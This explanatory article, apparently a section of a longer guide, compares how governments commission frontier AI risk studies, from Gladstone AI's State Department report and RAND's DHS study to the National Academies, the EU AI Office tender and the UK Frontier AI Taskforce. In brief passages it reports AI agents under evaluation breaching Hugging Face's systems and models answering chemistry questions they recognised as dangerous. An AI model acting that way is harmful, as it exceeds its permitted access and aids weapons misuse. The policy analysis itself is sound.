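# How governments commission studies of frontier AI risk: contractors, in-house teams, expert panels and disclaimers

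## What a government-commissioned AI risk study is

A government-commissioned AI risk study is an assessment of the dangers of artificial intelligence that a government pays for or formally requests, whoever writes it. These studies usually cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Officials want to know, for instance, how much a model would help an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon, or whether the people running an AI system could still stop it if it began to act against their instructions. Some studies review published research, while others are based on new tests of the models. Some also recommend what the government should do, and readers can easily mistake such a study for government policy.

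### Why governments went outside their ordinary staff

Ministries usually assess risks with their own staff, but in 2023 they lacked the staff to do this for frontier AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, and in June of that year only one was a frontier AI researcher, a doctoral student with three years in the field who had paused a PhD in April to join. Those figures come from the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a research team the UK set up inside the department. The report was also a recruitment advertisement, so the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, had some reason to make the starting point look bleak, though a count of one is hard to exaggerate.

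To test frontier models properly, the taskforce needed not only more people but also a lot of computing power and deeper access to the models than ordinary customers get. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both the computing power and the access. The taskforce relied on their promise to open their models to its researchers, and it worked with a data science team in the Prime Minister's office to get computing power.

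Hogarth argued that companies assessing their own models would be "marking their own homework", and that a neutral third party had to develop the tests. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, has a broader concern. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, he argued that industry funds so much AI research that the field leans towards commercial applications and neglects the effects on society. This was a problem for officials, because many of the people who knew enough to write a study were likely to have some tie to the companies it was about.

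A ministry that recruited and trained specialists at the normal speed of a civil service would also risk assessing systems that nobody used any more. Early in 2025, AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a human programmer just under ten minutes; a year later the figure was about half an hour, according to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The UN's scientific panel on AI gave a starker warning in July 2026 that clear evidence may arrive too late for anyone to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

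Governments that now have their own specialists still work with outside organisations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a benchmark called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, produced it with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body that began as the AI Safety Institute. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

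Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company had the skill and capacity to build good tests, while the government understood the range of risks and could bring the right people together. The government also picked chemistry as the subject. Fenkell was describing the usefulness of his own company, so his account deserves some scepticism, but it fits what the British found in 2023.

### Three forms

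In the simplest arrangement, a government pays an outside firm, university or non-profit to write the study under a funding agreement, and the author's job ends on delivery. The example that drew the most attention is the study that Gladstone AI, a small US company, wrote for the US State Department. One such funding offer, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), came from the department's Office of the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund. It invited US organisations, including commercial ones, to propose a "comprehensive assessment" of the security risks of advanced AI. The office expected to make one award of at most $250,000 and gave applicants about a month to respond.

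That award was a cooperative agreement, a type of US assistance award for a public purpose in which the agency stays substantially involved in the work. The main alternative is a procurement contract, by which an agency buys a service for its own use. The choice affects how closely officials work with the author.

A government can also build an in-house team. It hires researchers or borrows them on secondment (a temporary posting in which they keep their post elsewhere), and has them test models and report to ministers. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce is the standard example.

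The third form is the appointed panel, in which one or more governments arrange for a group of experts to write or guide an assessment while a staff, called the secretariat, organises the work. The two main examples are the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members.

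Real cases mix these forms. The taskforce brought in outside partners from its first months, including the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. The International AI Safety Report counts as a panel, but *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, names the UK government as the commissioner and places the secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor. DualChem fits none of the three neatly because Scale and CAISSI worked under an agreement that lets a government body and a company do joint research.

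A practical way to sort the mixed cases is by who is responsible for the text. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the International AI Safety Report, and its writers have full discretion over the content. Ministers answered to Parliament for the taskforce, as they do for any other part of the department. When the author is paid, responsibility depends on the agreement, which is one reason to read the agreement before the study.

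### The steps of a commission

Every commission needs a mandate, which is a written question with its scope and limits. The State Department's 2022 notice is a fairly clear example. It covered the risk that dangerous AI capabilities would spread, with particular attention to the research and development stage. It also covered accidents as well as deliberate harm, and it named misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The commissioning body then has to choose who will write the study and its legal form. This often overlaps with drafting the question, because a question that a small firm can study in a few months may be unworkable for a panel accountable to thirty governments.

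The sponsor should check for conflicts of interest before the authors start, or at least before anyone relies on their work. These conflicts are financial, professional or institutional ties that could bias an author's judgement or appear to. The taskforce applied its department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy to all appointments.

Drafting and review come next. Outside specialists read early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", so reviewers have no veto.

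When the study is ready, the sponsor decides whether to publish it and how to label it. Many sponsors practise official distancing, which means using statements, labels or procedures to separate their own position from the report. Bengio and colleagues state in their disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, any individual writer or even the chair. The last step is to check for uptake, meaning traceable use of the study in later policy, law, spending or negotiation.

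Sponsors sometimes skip or postpone steps. When the UN General Assembly founded its panel, governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution. They did not settle how the panel would set its rules of procedure, which in comparable bodies on climate and biodiversity cover conflicts of interest and the approval of reports.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

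Accuracy is one test of whether a commission has gone well, but accurate reports often go unread. A widely used framework from research on environmental policy adds two more tests. David Cash and colleagues published it in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a companion working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), gives the fullest definitions.

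Credibility is whether a reader judges the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most readers can't check this themselves, so they rely on signs such as who took part, which organisations lent their names, and whether the process looked like science or like bargaining between interests. The choice of author therefore matters a lot in AI, where few officials could check a technical claim.

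Information is salient if it bears on a choice the reader has to make. A study can lack salience because it comes too early or too late, or because it is too broad to use. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions of little interest to the governments it was written for. Those governments largely ignored it.

Legitimacy is whether the reader thinks the process was fair and took account of the people it affects. Even an accurate and timely study can lack legitimacy. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries began to ask why so few scientists from their part of the world were involved.

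All three tests in the framework depend on who is judging, so the same study may be credible to a security official but not to an AI company. A study has to meet a minimum on each test with several audiences at once, so a high score on one test does not make up for failing another.

Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another, as with the IPCC. Governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and long rounds of review help the science stand up to scrutiny. But this process takes six to seven years per cycle, according to Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. On that schedule, an AI assessment begun in October 2022, when the State Department posted its notice, would appear in late 2028 at the earliest and describe systems several generations old.

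The UN's AI panel publishes annual reports and, between them, short thematic briefs that get less scientific scrutiny. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's first brief dealt with a security breach from the same summer, and the panel released it as an "advance unedited version". Publishing so quickly is excellent for salience, but whether credibility suffers depends on how well the early findings hold up.

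Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. Agencies get an assessment built around their own needs, but the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, outside organisations with long-term government sponsorship, as independent assessors.

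The framework has a decent empirical base. Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on crisis communication. The cases in the working paper include fisheries, water management and El Niño forecasting. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* also applies the framework to health advice, under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy. Its weakness is that nobody can say in advance where the minimums lie. Cash and colleagues say only that they exist and that they vary between issues and over time. So after a government ignores a study, an observer can nearly always find a test that the study failed. The framework works better as a checklist for planning a commission than as a way to predict which studies will matter.

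### Timeline, October 2022 to October 2026

- 26 October 2022: The US State Department advertises for an assessment of the security risks of advanced AI.
- 7 September 2023: The UK gives its AI research team the name Frontier AI Taskforce and publishes the team's first progress report.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, ask for what becomes the International AI Safety Report.
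- March 2024: Gladstone AI publishes its study for the State Department.
- 31 May 2024: Applications close for the U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, a $2 million notice.
- 12 November 2024: Applications close for the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, worth $4 million.
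- January 2025: The first International AI Safety Report appears.
- February 2025: Scale AI's partnership with the US AI Safety Institute becomes public.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes its scientific panel on AI.
- 25 November 2025: The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) covers technical safeguards and risk management.
- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report appears.
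- 3 March 2026: The UN panel holds its first meeting, in New York.
- June 2026: Executive Order 14409 sets up classified US assessments of frontier models.
- 1 July 2026: The UN panel releases its first assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva.
- 21 July 2026: Applications close for a second $4 million round on molecular models, from which the U.S. Department of State expects to make two to five awards.
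- 3 August 2026: The White House announces a finished framework for voluntary model testing but does not release the document, reports Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
- September 2026: The framework is still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- 21 September 2026: The UN panel issues its first thematic brief, on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI.
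- 25 September 2026: The UN panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed, reports Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*.
- 4 October 2026: President Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, in the account of ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026); its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, adds Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.
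- 28 October 2026: Scale AI publishes DualChem.

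## Hiring an outside author: small firm, research centre or academy

Gladstone AI, which won the State Department's 2022 competition, had only four people. An unusual amount is publicly known about how the firm got the job, what the money paid for and where experts thought the work fell short. RAND, a large non-profit research organisation, studied some of the same topics for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024, which allows a fairly direct comparison between a small firm and an established institution.

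### How Gladstone got the job

The idea for the study came partly from the firm. Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. The brothers had earlier run an AI company that went through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up programme. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, convinced them that larger models would keep getting more capable. They told VentureBeat that they then left their company and spent a year doing safety research and briefing defence officials in the US, Canada and the UK.

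In Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers say that officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but told them another team or department was responsible. In late 2021 they found interest at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams already dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. After briefings by Jeremie Harris and Beall, the bureau advertised for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The department did not answer Time's question about what it decided.

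The people who had alerted the bureau to the problem won the open competition to assess it. That happens often enough in government, but rivals had only 33 days, from 26 October to 28 November 2022, to write a proposal on a subject that Gladstone had been discussing with the bureau for about a year. The timing also limited the number of competitors, because few research organisations had much reason to work on the security risks of advanced AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two days after applications closed. An official who wants a real choice of authors could publish a draft of the question a few months early.

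Accounts differ on when the work began. Time and GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, both date the commission to November 2022, while VentureBeat says the work started in October. Neither date fits well with a competition that was open until 28 November. A more plausible date is 11 January 2023, when the firm received its most recent award according to HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa*, a company profile on a website that compiles federal award data. The authors say their work took thirteen months, which would run from 11 January to mid-February 2024, and they delivered the report on 26 February.

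### Contract or cooperative agreement

Time called the award a "federal contract", and Jeremie Harris called it a contract when speaking to GZERO, but the State Department had advertised a cooperative agreement. Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, the choice between the two depends on whether the agency is mainly buying something for itself or mainly supporting someone else's work for a public purpose.

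By that test, the Gladstone study is an odd fit for a cooperative agreement. The bureau wanted a report to inform its own decision, which sounds more like a purchase than support for someone else's project. The most likely explanation is habit. The office that ran the competition is a fund that makes assistance awards, and it had used a cooperative agreement a year earlier for an $8.5 million programme on dangerous pathogens, the U.S. Department of State's *Global Biological Threat Reduction and Border Security*. It used cooperative agreements again for its later AI notices.

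The public award data do not show what kind of agreement the two sides signed. HigherGov labels Gladstone a federal contract recipient, but the profile's columns for contracts and grants are both blank. The $250,000 reported in the press equals the ceiling in the notice. Time took the figure from "public records", which may mean the notice, so it is safest to treat $250,000 as the most that Gladstone could have received.

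The choice of instrument affects both the rights to the finished work and how the award can be challenged. Under the federal rules for assistance awards, the recipient can hold the copyright in what it writes, while the government keeps a free licence to reproduce and publish the work for federal purposes. That may be why Gladstone could put the report on its own website two weeks after delivery. A losing bidder for a procurement contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, but the office generally doesn't hear complaints about cooperative agreements.

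The "substantial involvement" that comes with a cooperative agreement can mean quite a lot of supervision and, for a four-person firm, a lot of paperwork. The same office set out its terms in a U.S. Department of State notice with a deadline of 31 May 2024, for a $2 million project to protect AI developers against theft. Selected applicants had to include any changes the office suggested in their full application. They had to meet officials before starting any work, submit a draft work plan within 30 days of the award and revise it after the office commented. They then had to send the office quarterly progress and financial reports, extra reports whenever officials asked, and copies of all the materials they developed.

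Gladstone's terms may have been lighter, since its award was an eighth of the size. Terms like these still deserve as much attention as the price, because a sponsor that can revise the work plan has influence over a study before anyone drafts its conclusions. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), an analysis of federal funding notices, treats the notices' review criteria and restrictions as a form of AI governance.

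### What the money bought

If all four people at Gladstone worked full time for thirteen months, the award paid for 52 person-months at about $4,800 each. That is roughly $58,000 per person per year, which has to cover tax, travel, insurance and rent as well as salaries. People who understand both AI and national security can earn far more than that in Washington, so the four probably did not all work on it full time. The report has three named authors, and if they each worked half time, the rate would be about $12,800 per person-month, which is much more believable.

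The State Department got the study cheaply. A firm that accepts a low price may expect some other return, such as reputation or influence, and officials should ask what it is before they sign. The question would have been reasonable here, because Beall launched a political fundraising committee on AI safety the day the report came out.

For *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spoke to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian government officials, people from large cloud computing providers and AI safety organisations, and experts in security and computing. They also had "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier AI companies. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that these included technical and leadership teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

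Jeremie Harris told GZERO that when he and his co-authors chose whom to interview, they already knew who the field's main contributors were and had spoken to many of them personally. From there they tried to reach every important group with informed views, including people sceptical of AI risk. Choosing interviewees this way is useful for learning things that companies would not say officially, but it is a poor guide to how common a view is, because the sample depends on whom the interviewers happened to know.

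They also ran workshops where weapons of mass destruction specialists from across the US government challenged their analysis and recommendations. The cooperative agreement probably helped, because a start-up would struggle to gather those specialists by itself, whereas a State Department bureau whose brief covers nuclear and biological weapons can invite them.

The bureau saw some results before the thirteen months were up. The final report cites an earlier document from 2023, "Deliverable 2", which surveyed AI technologies and the direction of AI research, with sections on the risks and the main companies. Interim deliverables of this kind let a sponsor catch a misunderstanding while there is still time to fix it. They were especially useful in 2023 because OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, about two months into the work, and the final report used the model as a yardstick.

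The State Department received the final 247-page document exactly sixteen months after the notice was posted. Selecting the author took about two and a half of those months.

### The five lines of effort

The bureau had asked for a risk assessment, and Harris and colleagues gave it a plan for new laws, agencies and treaties. They grouped the measures into five "lines of effort", a military term for sets of tasks that serve one goal.

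1. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set interim safeguards. It would create an AI Observatory to track the field, impose temporary safety rules on developers, set up a task force to oversee them, and tighten controls on advanced chips and the rest of the AI supply chain.
2. Agencies would prepare for emergencies. They would train officials, agree on the warning signs of a serious AI incident and write contingency plans.
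3. The government would pay for technical safety research, including work on keeping very capable systems under control, and would develop safety and security standards.
4. Over four years or more, Congress would create a regulator with the power to license advanced AI, along with criminal and civil liability for harm. The regulator would also have emergency powers.
5. The United States would try to write the same safeguards into international law, with an international agency to check compliance and a joint regime with allies to control the supply chain.

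The order matters to the argument because the early controls are meant to give the government time to build a competent regulator.

The study proposed a measure for deciding how strict the controls should be, called the AI breakout timeline. This is the time someone would need to train a system from scratch to match the current best. Nuclear policy has a similar measure, the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A regulator would find out how much warning the emergency planners in the second line of effort need, then set limits on computing power that guarantee at least that much. In the study's worked example, the limits leave 18 months before anyone could train an equivalent of GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions.

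Under the most drastic measures, Time reported, Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and companies would need government permission to train and deploy models above a lower limit. Authorities would also urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. People who broke the ban could go to prison.

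### Criticism of the evidence

Much of the criticism concerned a single statistic. Experts at frontier companies had put the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The report described these estimates as informal and probably biased, as Egan noted, but such figures are repeated far more widely than their caveats. Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* says that one of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that they had asked only "5-10" people. He also said that the people working on the most advanced systems gave higher figures in every case.

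The question was also ambiguous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) is one of the most detailed reviews, pointed out that an election result can have global and irreversible effects, so it was unclear whether a presidential election swung by AI would count. No AI catastrophe happened in 2024, but that is weak evidence about the estimates' accuracy, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

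Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the report about the danger but thought it had not proved its case. It quoted alarming remarks by three people at AI companies, and a sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried people out of 200. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of all those interviewed thought their company was unprepared. He found the report useful for a reader new to the subject but unlikely to persuade an informed sceptic.

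The lack of standard questions was probably the study's most avoidable weakness. The researchers were already holding more than 200 conversations, and asking everyone the same five questions would have added almost no work. A sponsor can require this in the work plan.

The deeper objection was that nobody had the evidence the report needed. Krietzberg quotes its admission that there is "no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI system will behave dangerously". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can outperform people across all economically or strategically important work.) The report added that there was no evidence such a system would behave safely either. It relied instead on theoretical arguments and on experiments with weaker models, and acknowledged that this approach had significant limitations.

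The references in the executive summary show how thin the material was. Its opening claim is that AI is creating new categories of risk comparable to weapons of mass destruction. The four sources cited are the authors' own Deliverable 2, a theoretical paper on power-seeking, a Twitter post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive. A company that sells AI has reasons to describe it as powerful, and the authors conceded that AI companies may have incentives to exaggerate how soon their systems will reach human level.

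In fairness, better evidence hardly existed in 2023, though an author writing today could cite the 2026 breach at Hugging Face. The study's main answer to this lack of evidence was that the harm could be extreme and irreversible, so a plan to prevent it needs a wide margin of safety. That is a sensible reason to act before there is proof, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend or forbid, which was the point in dispute over the proposals.

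David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, took a middle position. He told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" about AI but also many real threats. He doubted that AGI was close, but he liked the proposals on protecting the supply chain and thought the five lines of effort contained good ideas. He also wanted attention given to algorithmic bias, deepfakes and disinformation. The report deliberately left out most other kinds of risk, while acknowledging that they were important.

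### Criticism of the proposals

Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought it "extremely unlikely" that the US government would ban large training runs. He told Time that existing policy used computing power to trigger extra reporting and oversight, and that this was unlikely to change without an outside shock. He had seen only Time's summary of the recommendation, but his point did not depend on the details.

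The fiercest dispute was over where to set the limits. The report included an example of a licensing scheme that sorted models into tiers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to Mowshowitz, the second tier began at 10²³ operations, the third at 10²⁴ and the fourth at 10²⁵. The fourth tier was for models considered too dangerous to develop for the time being. An outside estimate for GPT-4 was 2.1 × 10²⁵, about twice that limit, so the example would have put a product that millions of people were already using in the forbidden tier. Mowshowitz called this unreasonable without much stronger evidence. The lowest limit he considered realistic for an outright ban was 10²⁷, almost 50 times the estimate for GPT-4.

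One of the report's authors replied in the comments under the review that all the numbers illustrated how a regulator could calculate consistent limits, and that none was a recommendation. The field was moving so fast, the author said, that any fixed number would soon be out of date, and the report included several warnings about this. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said readers will treat an example as a proposal whatever the authors call it, so the warning has to appear next to the number every time. He was right. Other commentators had made the same mistake, though Time had correctly reported the limit as an example.

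Other readers raised a problem that affects any limit on computing power. As training methods improve, training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations, so a fixed limit protects less each year. A strict limit could even speed up these improvements by giving researchers a reason to use less computing power. The report acknowledged that controls based on computing power might eventually become impractical, and suggested that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research on more efficient training. It also conceded that this might harm the American industry and prove unworkable.

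The authors expected their proposed ban on releasing model weights to be unpopular. Edouard Harris told Time that he considered open source "overall massively positive for the world" and that they had spent a long time looking for an alternative. They didn't find one, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety features, and a company can't take the weights back once it has released them. These are reasons to think open release could be dangerous, but they don't show that one country can stop it. Allen, who had some sympathy with the concern, wondered whether developers would simply move to Europe. The authors had a weaker answer to this, which relied mostly on their hopes for international law.

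Mowshowitz also noticed that the report left out what he considered the best arguments against regulating AI at all, namely that governments often regulate badly and that large companies can learn to turn the rules to their advantage. He thought the case for action survived both objections, but he wanted the report to address them. The interviewees included sceptics, so the material for doing so was probably available.

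### How a scoring sheet treats a newcomer

Whether a firm like Gladstone would beat an institution like RAND in an open competition depends on how officials score the bids. The U.S. Department of State published its weights for a notice that closed in May 2024: 30% for technical understanding, 20% each for the proposed activities, budget and past performance, and 10% for organisational capability. The project was different from Gladstone's, but it came from the same office and dealt with a related subject.

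In an invented example, a government scores two bidders on a ten-point scale. The new firm is cheap and knows the technology very well, but it has almost no track record. The large centre is expensive but solid on everything else.

| Criterion | Weight | New firm | Large centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 30% | 9 | 7 |
| Proposed activities | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Organisational capability | 10% | 5 | 9 |
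| Budget | 20% | 9 | 5 |
| Past performance | 20% | 3 | 9 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The firm's total is 2.7 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 7.2, and the centre's is 2.1 + 1.6 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 7.4. The centre has the higher total, even though the firm scores two points higher on the criterion with the most weight.

The firm received a 3 for past performance. The office judged this criterion on an applicant's grants and cooperative agreements over the previous five years, including whether it had met its objectives, followed the terms and finished on time. A firm that has never held such an award hasn't failed at any of this. If officials give it a neutral 5 instead, its total rises to 7.6 and it wins. A 4 would tie the two bidders, so the result depends on how one official scores a firm with no record.

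The legal form of the award also affects how officials treat bidders without a track record. In a competition for a federal procurement contract, officials may not count the lack of a record for or against a bidder. The State Department's notice for its cooperative agreement had no such rule, but an office that wants to give new entrants a fair chance can add one.

Officials were to score the budget on whether costs were realistic for the work as well as efficient. A bid that implied $4,800 per person-month might therefore gain marks for efficiency but lose them for being too cheap.

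### RAND and the federally funded centre

The Department of Homeland Security could hire an outside author without a competition because RAND runs a federally funded research and development centre for it, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024) traces the centre's legal basis to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The department awarded the centre's main contract to RAND without competition. It can place individual orders of up to $10 million under that contract, to a total of $495 million, according to HigherGov. RAND gets its costs back plus a fixed fee.

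In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the department to coordinate an assessment of threats to human civilisation. The resulting study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI alongside asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Nineteen people wrote it, and two of them, Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, made up the AI team.

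The preface identifies the task order for the study but does not give its price. HigherGov lists prices for other orders under the same contract. In September 2023, the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction ordered a year of work for up to $825,000, or about $69,000 a month. In June 2025, the directorate that co-sponsored the catastrophic risk study ordered 29 months of work for up to $1.5 million, or about $52,000 a month. Gladstone cost at most $19,000 a month. These orders were for different work, so the comparison is rough, but a centre like RAND seems to cost around three times as much per month as Gladstone did.

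RAND took at least thirteen months from order to publication, about as long as Gladstone, and its study covered six hazards. The task order's code suggests that it was issued in the 2023 fiscal year, which ended that September. The study came out about two weeks before *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) discussed it on 13 November 2024. The president had signed the law requiring the study about 22 months before publication, in December 2022.

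The two studies used very different standards of proof. Willis and colleagues wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" and little rigorous modelling for judging how likely or how severe AI risk is. They called the likelihood of a catastrophe deeply uncertain and gave no percentage. The same table gives frequencies for other hazards, such as about once every 15,000 years for a supereruption and about once a century for an asteroid big enough to destroy a city. The other study's estimate of 4% to 20% came from five to ten people and looks very weak next to those figures.

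RAND's caution also left gaps in its advice. For AI, its report listed measures such as human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. It marked response and recovery as not applicable because the ways things might go wrong were too uncertain, whereas Gladstone's report had devoted a whole line of effort to that subject. RAND's recommendation to develop plans and strategies where there is adequate evidence would make AI a low priority for planning, although the report also recommended adapting plans to uncertainties that nobody can resolve. An official writing an emergency plan that year would have found more to use in Gladstone's report, though RAND's would have been safer for defending a claim in front of a hostile committee.

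RAND and Gladstone also had access to different information. The RAND report thanks officials at Homeland Security, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the health department. Federal rules let centres of this type see sensitive government data that ordinary contractors can't, provided the centres have no organisational conflicts of interest. Gladstone's advantage was its contacts inside the AI companies, who could describe what was happening before anyone published it.

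The centre and the department must both agree to any research the centre takes on, so RAND can turn down a question it dislikes. The centre also sends drafts to reviewers, who in this case were Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff, a well-known scholar of risk perception. Still, RAND depends on the department for a contract worth up to half a billion dollars. Gladstone had far less money at stake with its sponsor, though a small firm may need its next government client more than RAND does.

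### The National Academies

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine give a sponsor much less control. They are private non-profit bodies originating in an 1863 congressional charter, and agencies pay them to convene committees of experts, most of whom are unpaid. The sponsoring agency negotiates the written task and the budget. The committee then works independently, and the agency sees the report only after outside reviewers have finished with it.

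In 1997 Congress amended the Federal Advisory Committee Act to bar agencies from using the advice of any Academies committee they have managed or controlled. The Academies must publish the names of proposed members and let the public comment on them. They must also disclose any unavoidable conflict of interest, aim for a balanced membership and, except where secrecy laws apply, release the final report. They also name the main reviewers. Readers of an Academies report therefore know much more about how its authors were chosen than readers of Gladstone's report do.

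A recent AI study by the Academies took about as long as the Gladstone one, despite their reputation for slowness. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 told the Defense Department to hire them to study how AI could increase or reduce biological threats. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* came out a little over sixteen months later, in March 2025. President Trump had revoked the order that January, but the Academies still published the study. This arrangement suits a sponsor that wants a report to survive a change of government. It will frustrate a sponsor that wants to keep adjusting the question as the technology changes, because the committee works to a task that both sides fixed at the start.

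### The EU AI Office's tender

The European Union instead bought technical help as a service. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, put out a tender worth about €9 million, roughly forty times Gladstone's award.

The office split the work into six lots. Five covered separate risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. Splitting a tender lets a biosecurity specialist bid without needing expertise in hacking, but the office then needs capable staff of its own to combine the results. A single author like Gladstone at least gives the sponsor one continuous argument.

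The Commission is buying the work for its own use, much as in a US procurement contract, and it uses the contractors' findings to supervise companies. The contractors have much less claim to speak publicly about their findings than Gladstone or an Academies committee, but they may get far better access. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can require the company to provide access to it for testing, including its source code if necessary. Gladstone had to rely on what people at the companies were willing to tell it.

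## Building a team inside government: the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and its successor

The UK hired its own testers, whereas the European Union contracted its testing out. In April 2023, the government announced an initial £100 million for what it then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. That was about 500 times the maximum value of Gladstone's award, but the money also had to cover helping British organisations build and adopt AI, which was part of the team's first brief. Over the summer, the taskforce narrowed its focus to frontier risk and became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

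### An outside chair and a civil service director

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with stakes in AI companies, became chair that June. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, he described reporting jointly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, unusual access for the head of a small team in one department. The director was a civil servant, Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. The department's most senior official still had to account for the team's spending, under the same Treasury controls as the department's other spending.

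Pairing Hogarth with Ilott made sense because AI researchers were more likely to return a call from Hogarth than from a ministry, while Ilott knew how to get a post approved and a bill paid. Hogarth joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service". The progress reports don't explain who would decide if the two disagreed, and a government copying the arrangement should settle that in writing.

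The advisory board included AI researchers such as Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and Yoshua Bengio. Its security officials included the deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, joined to represent people who would use AI at work.

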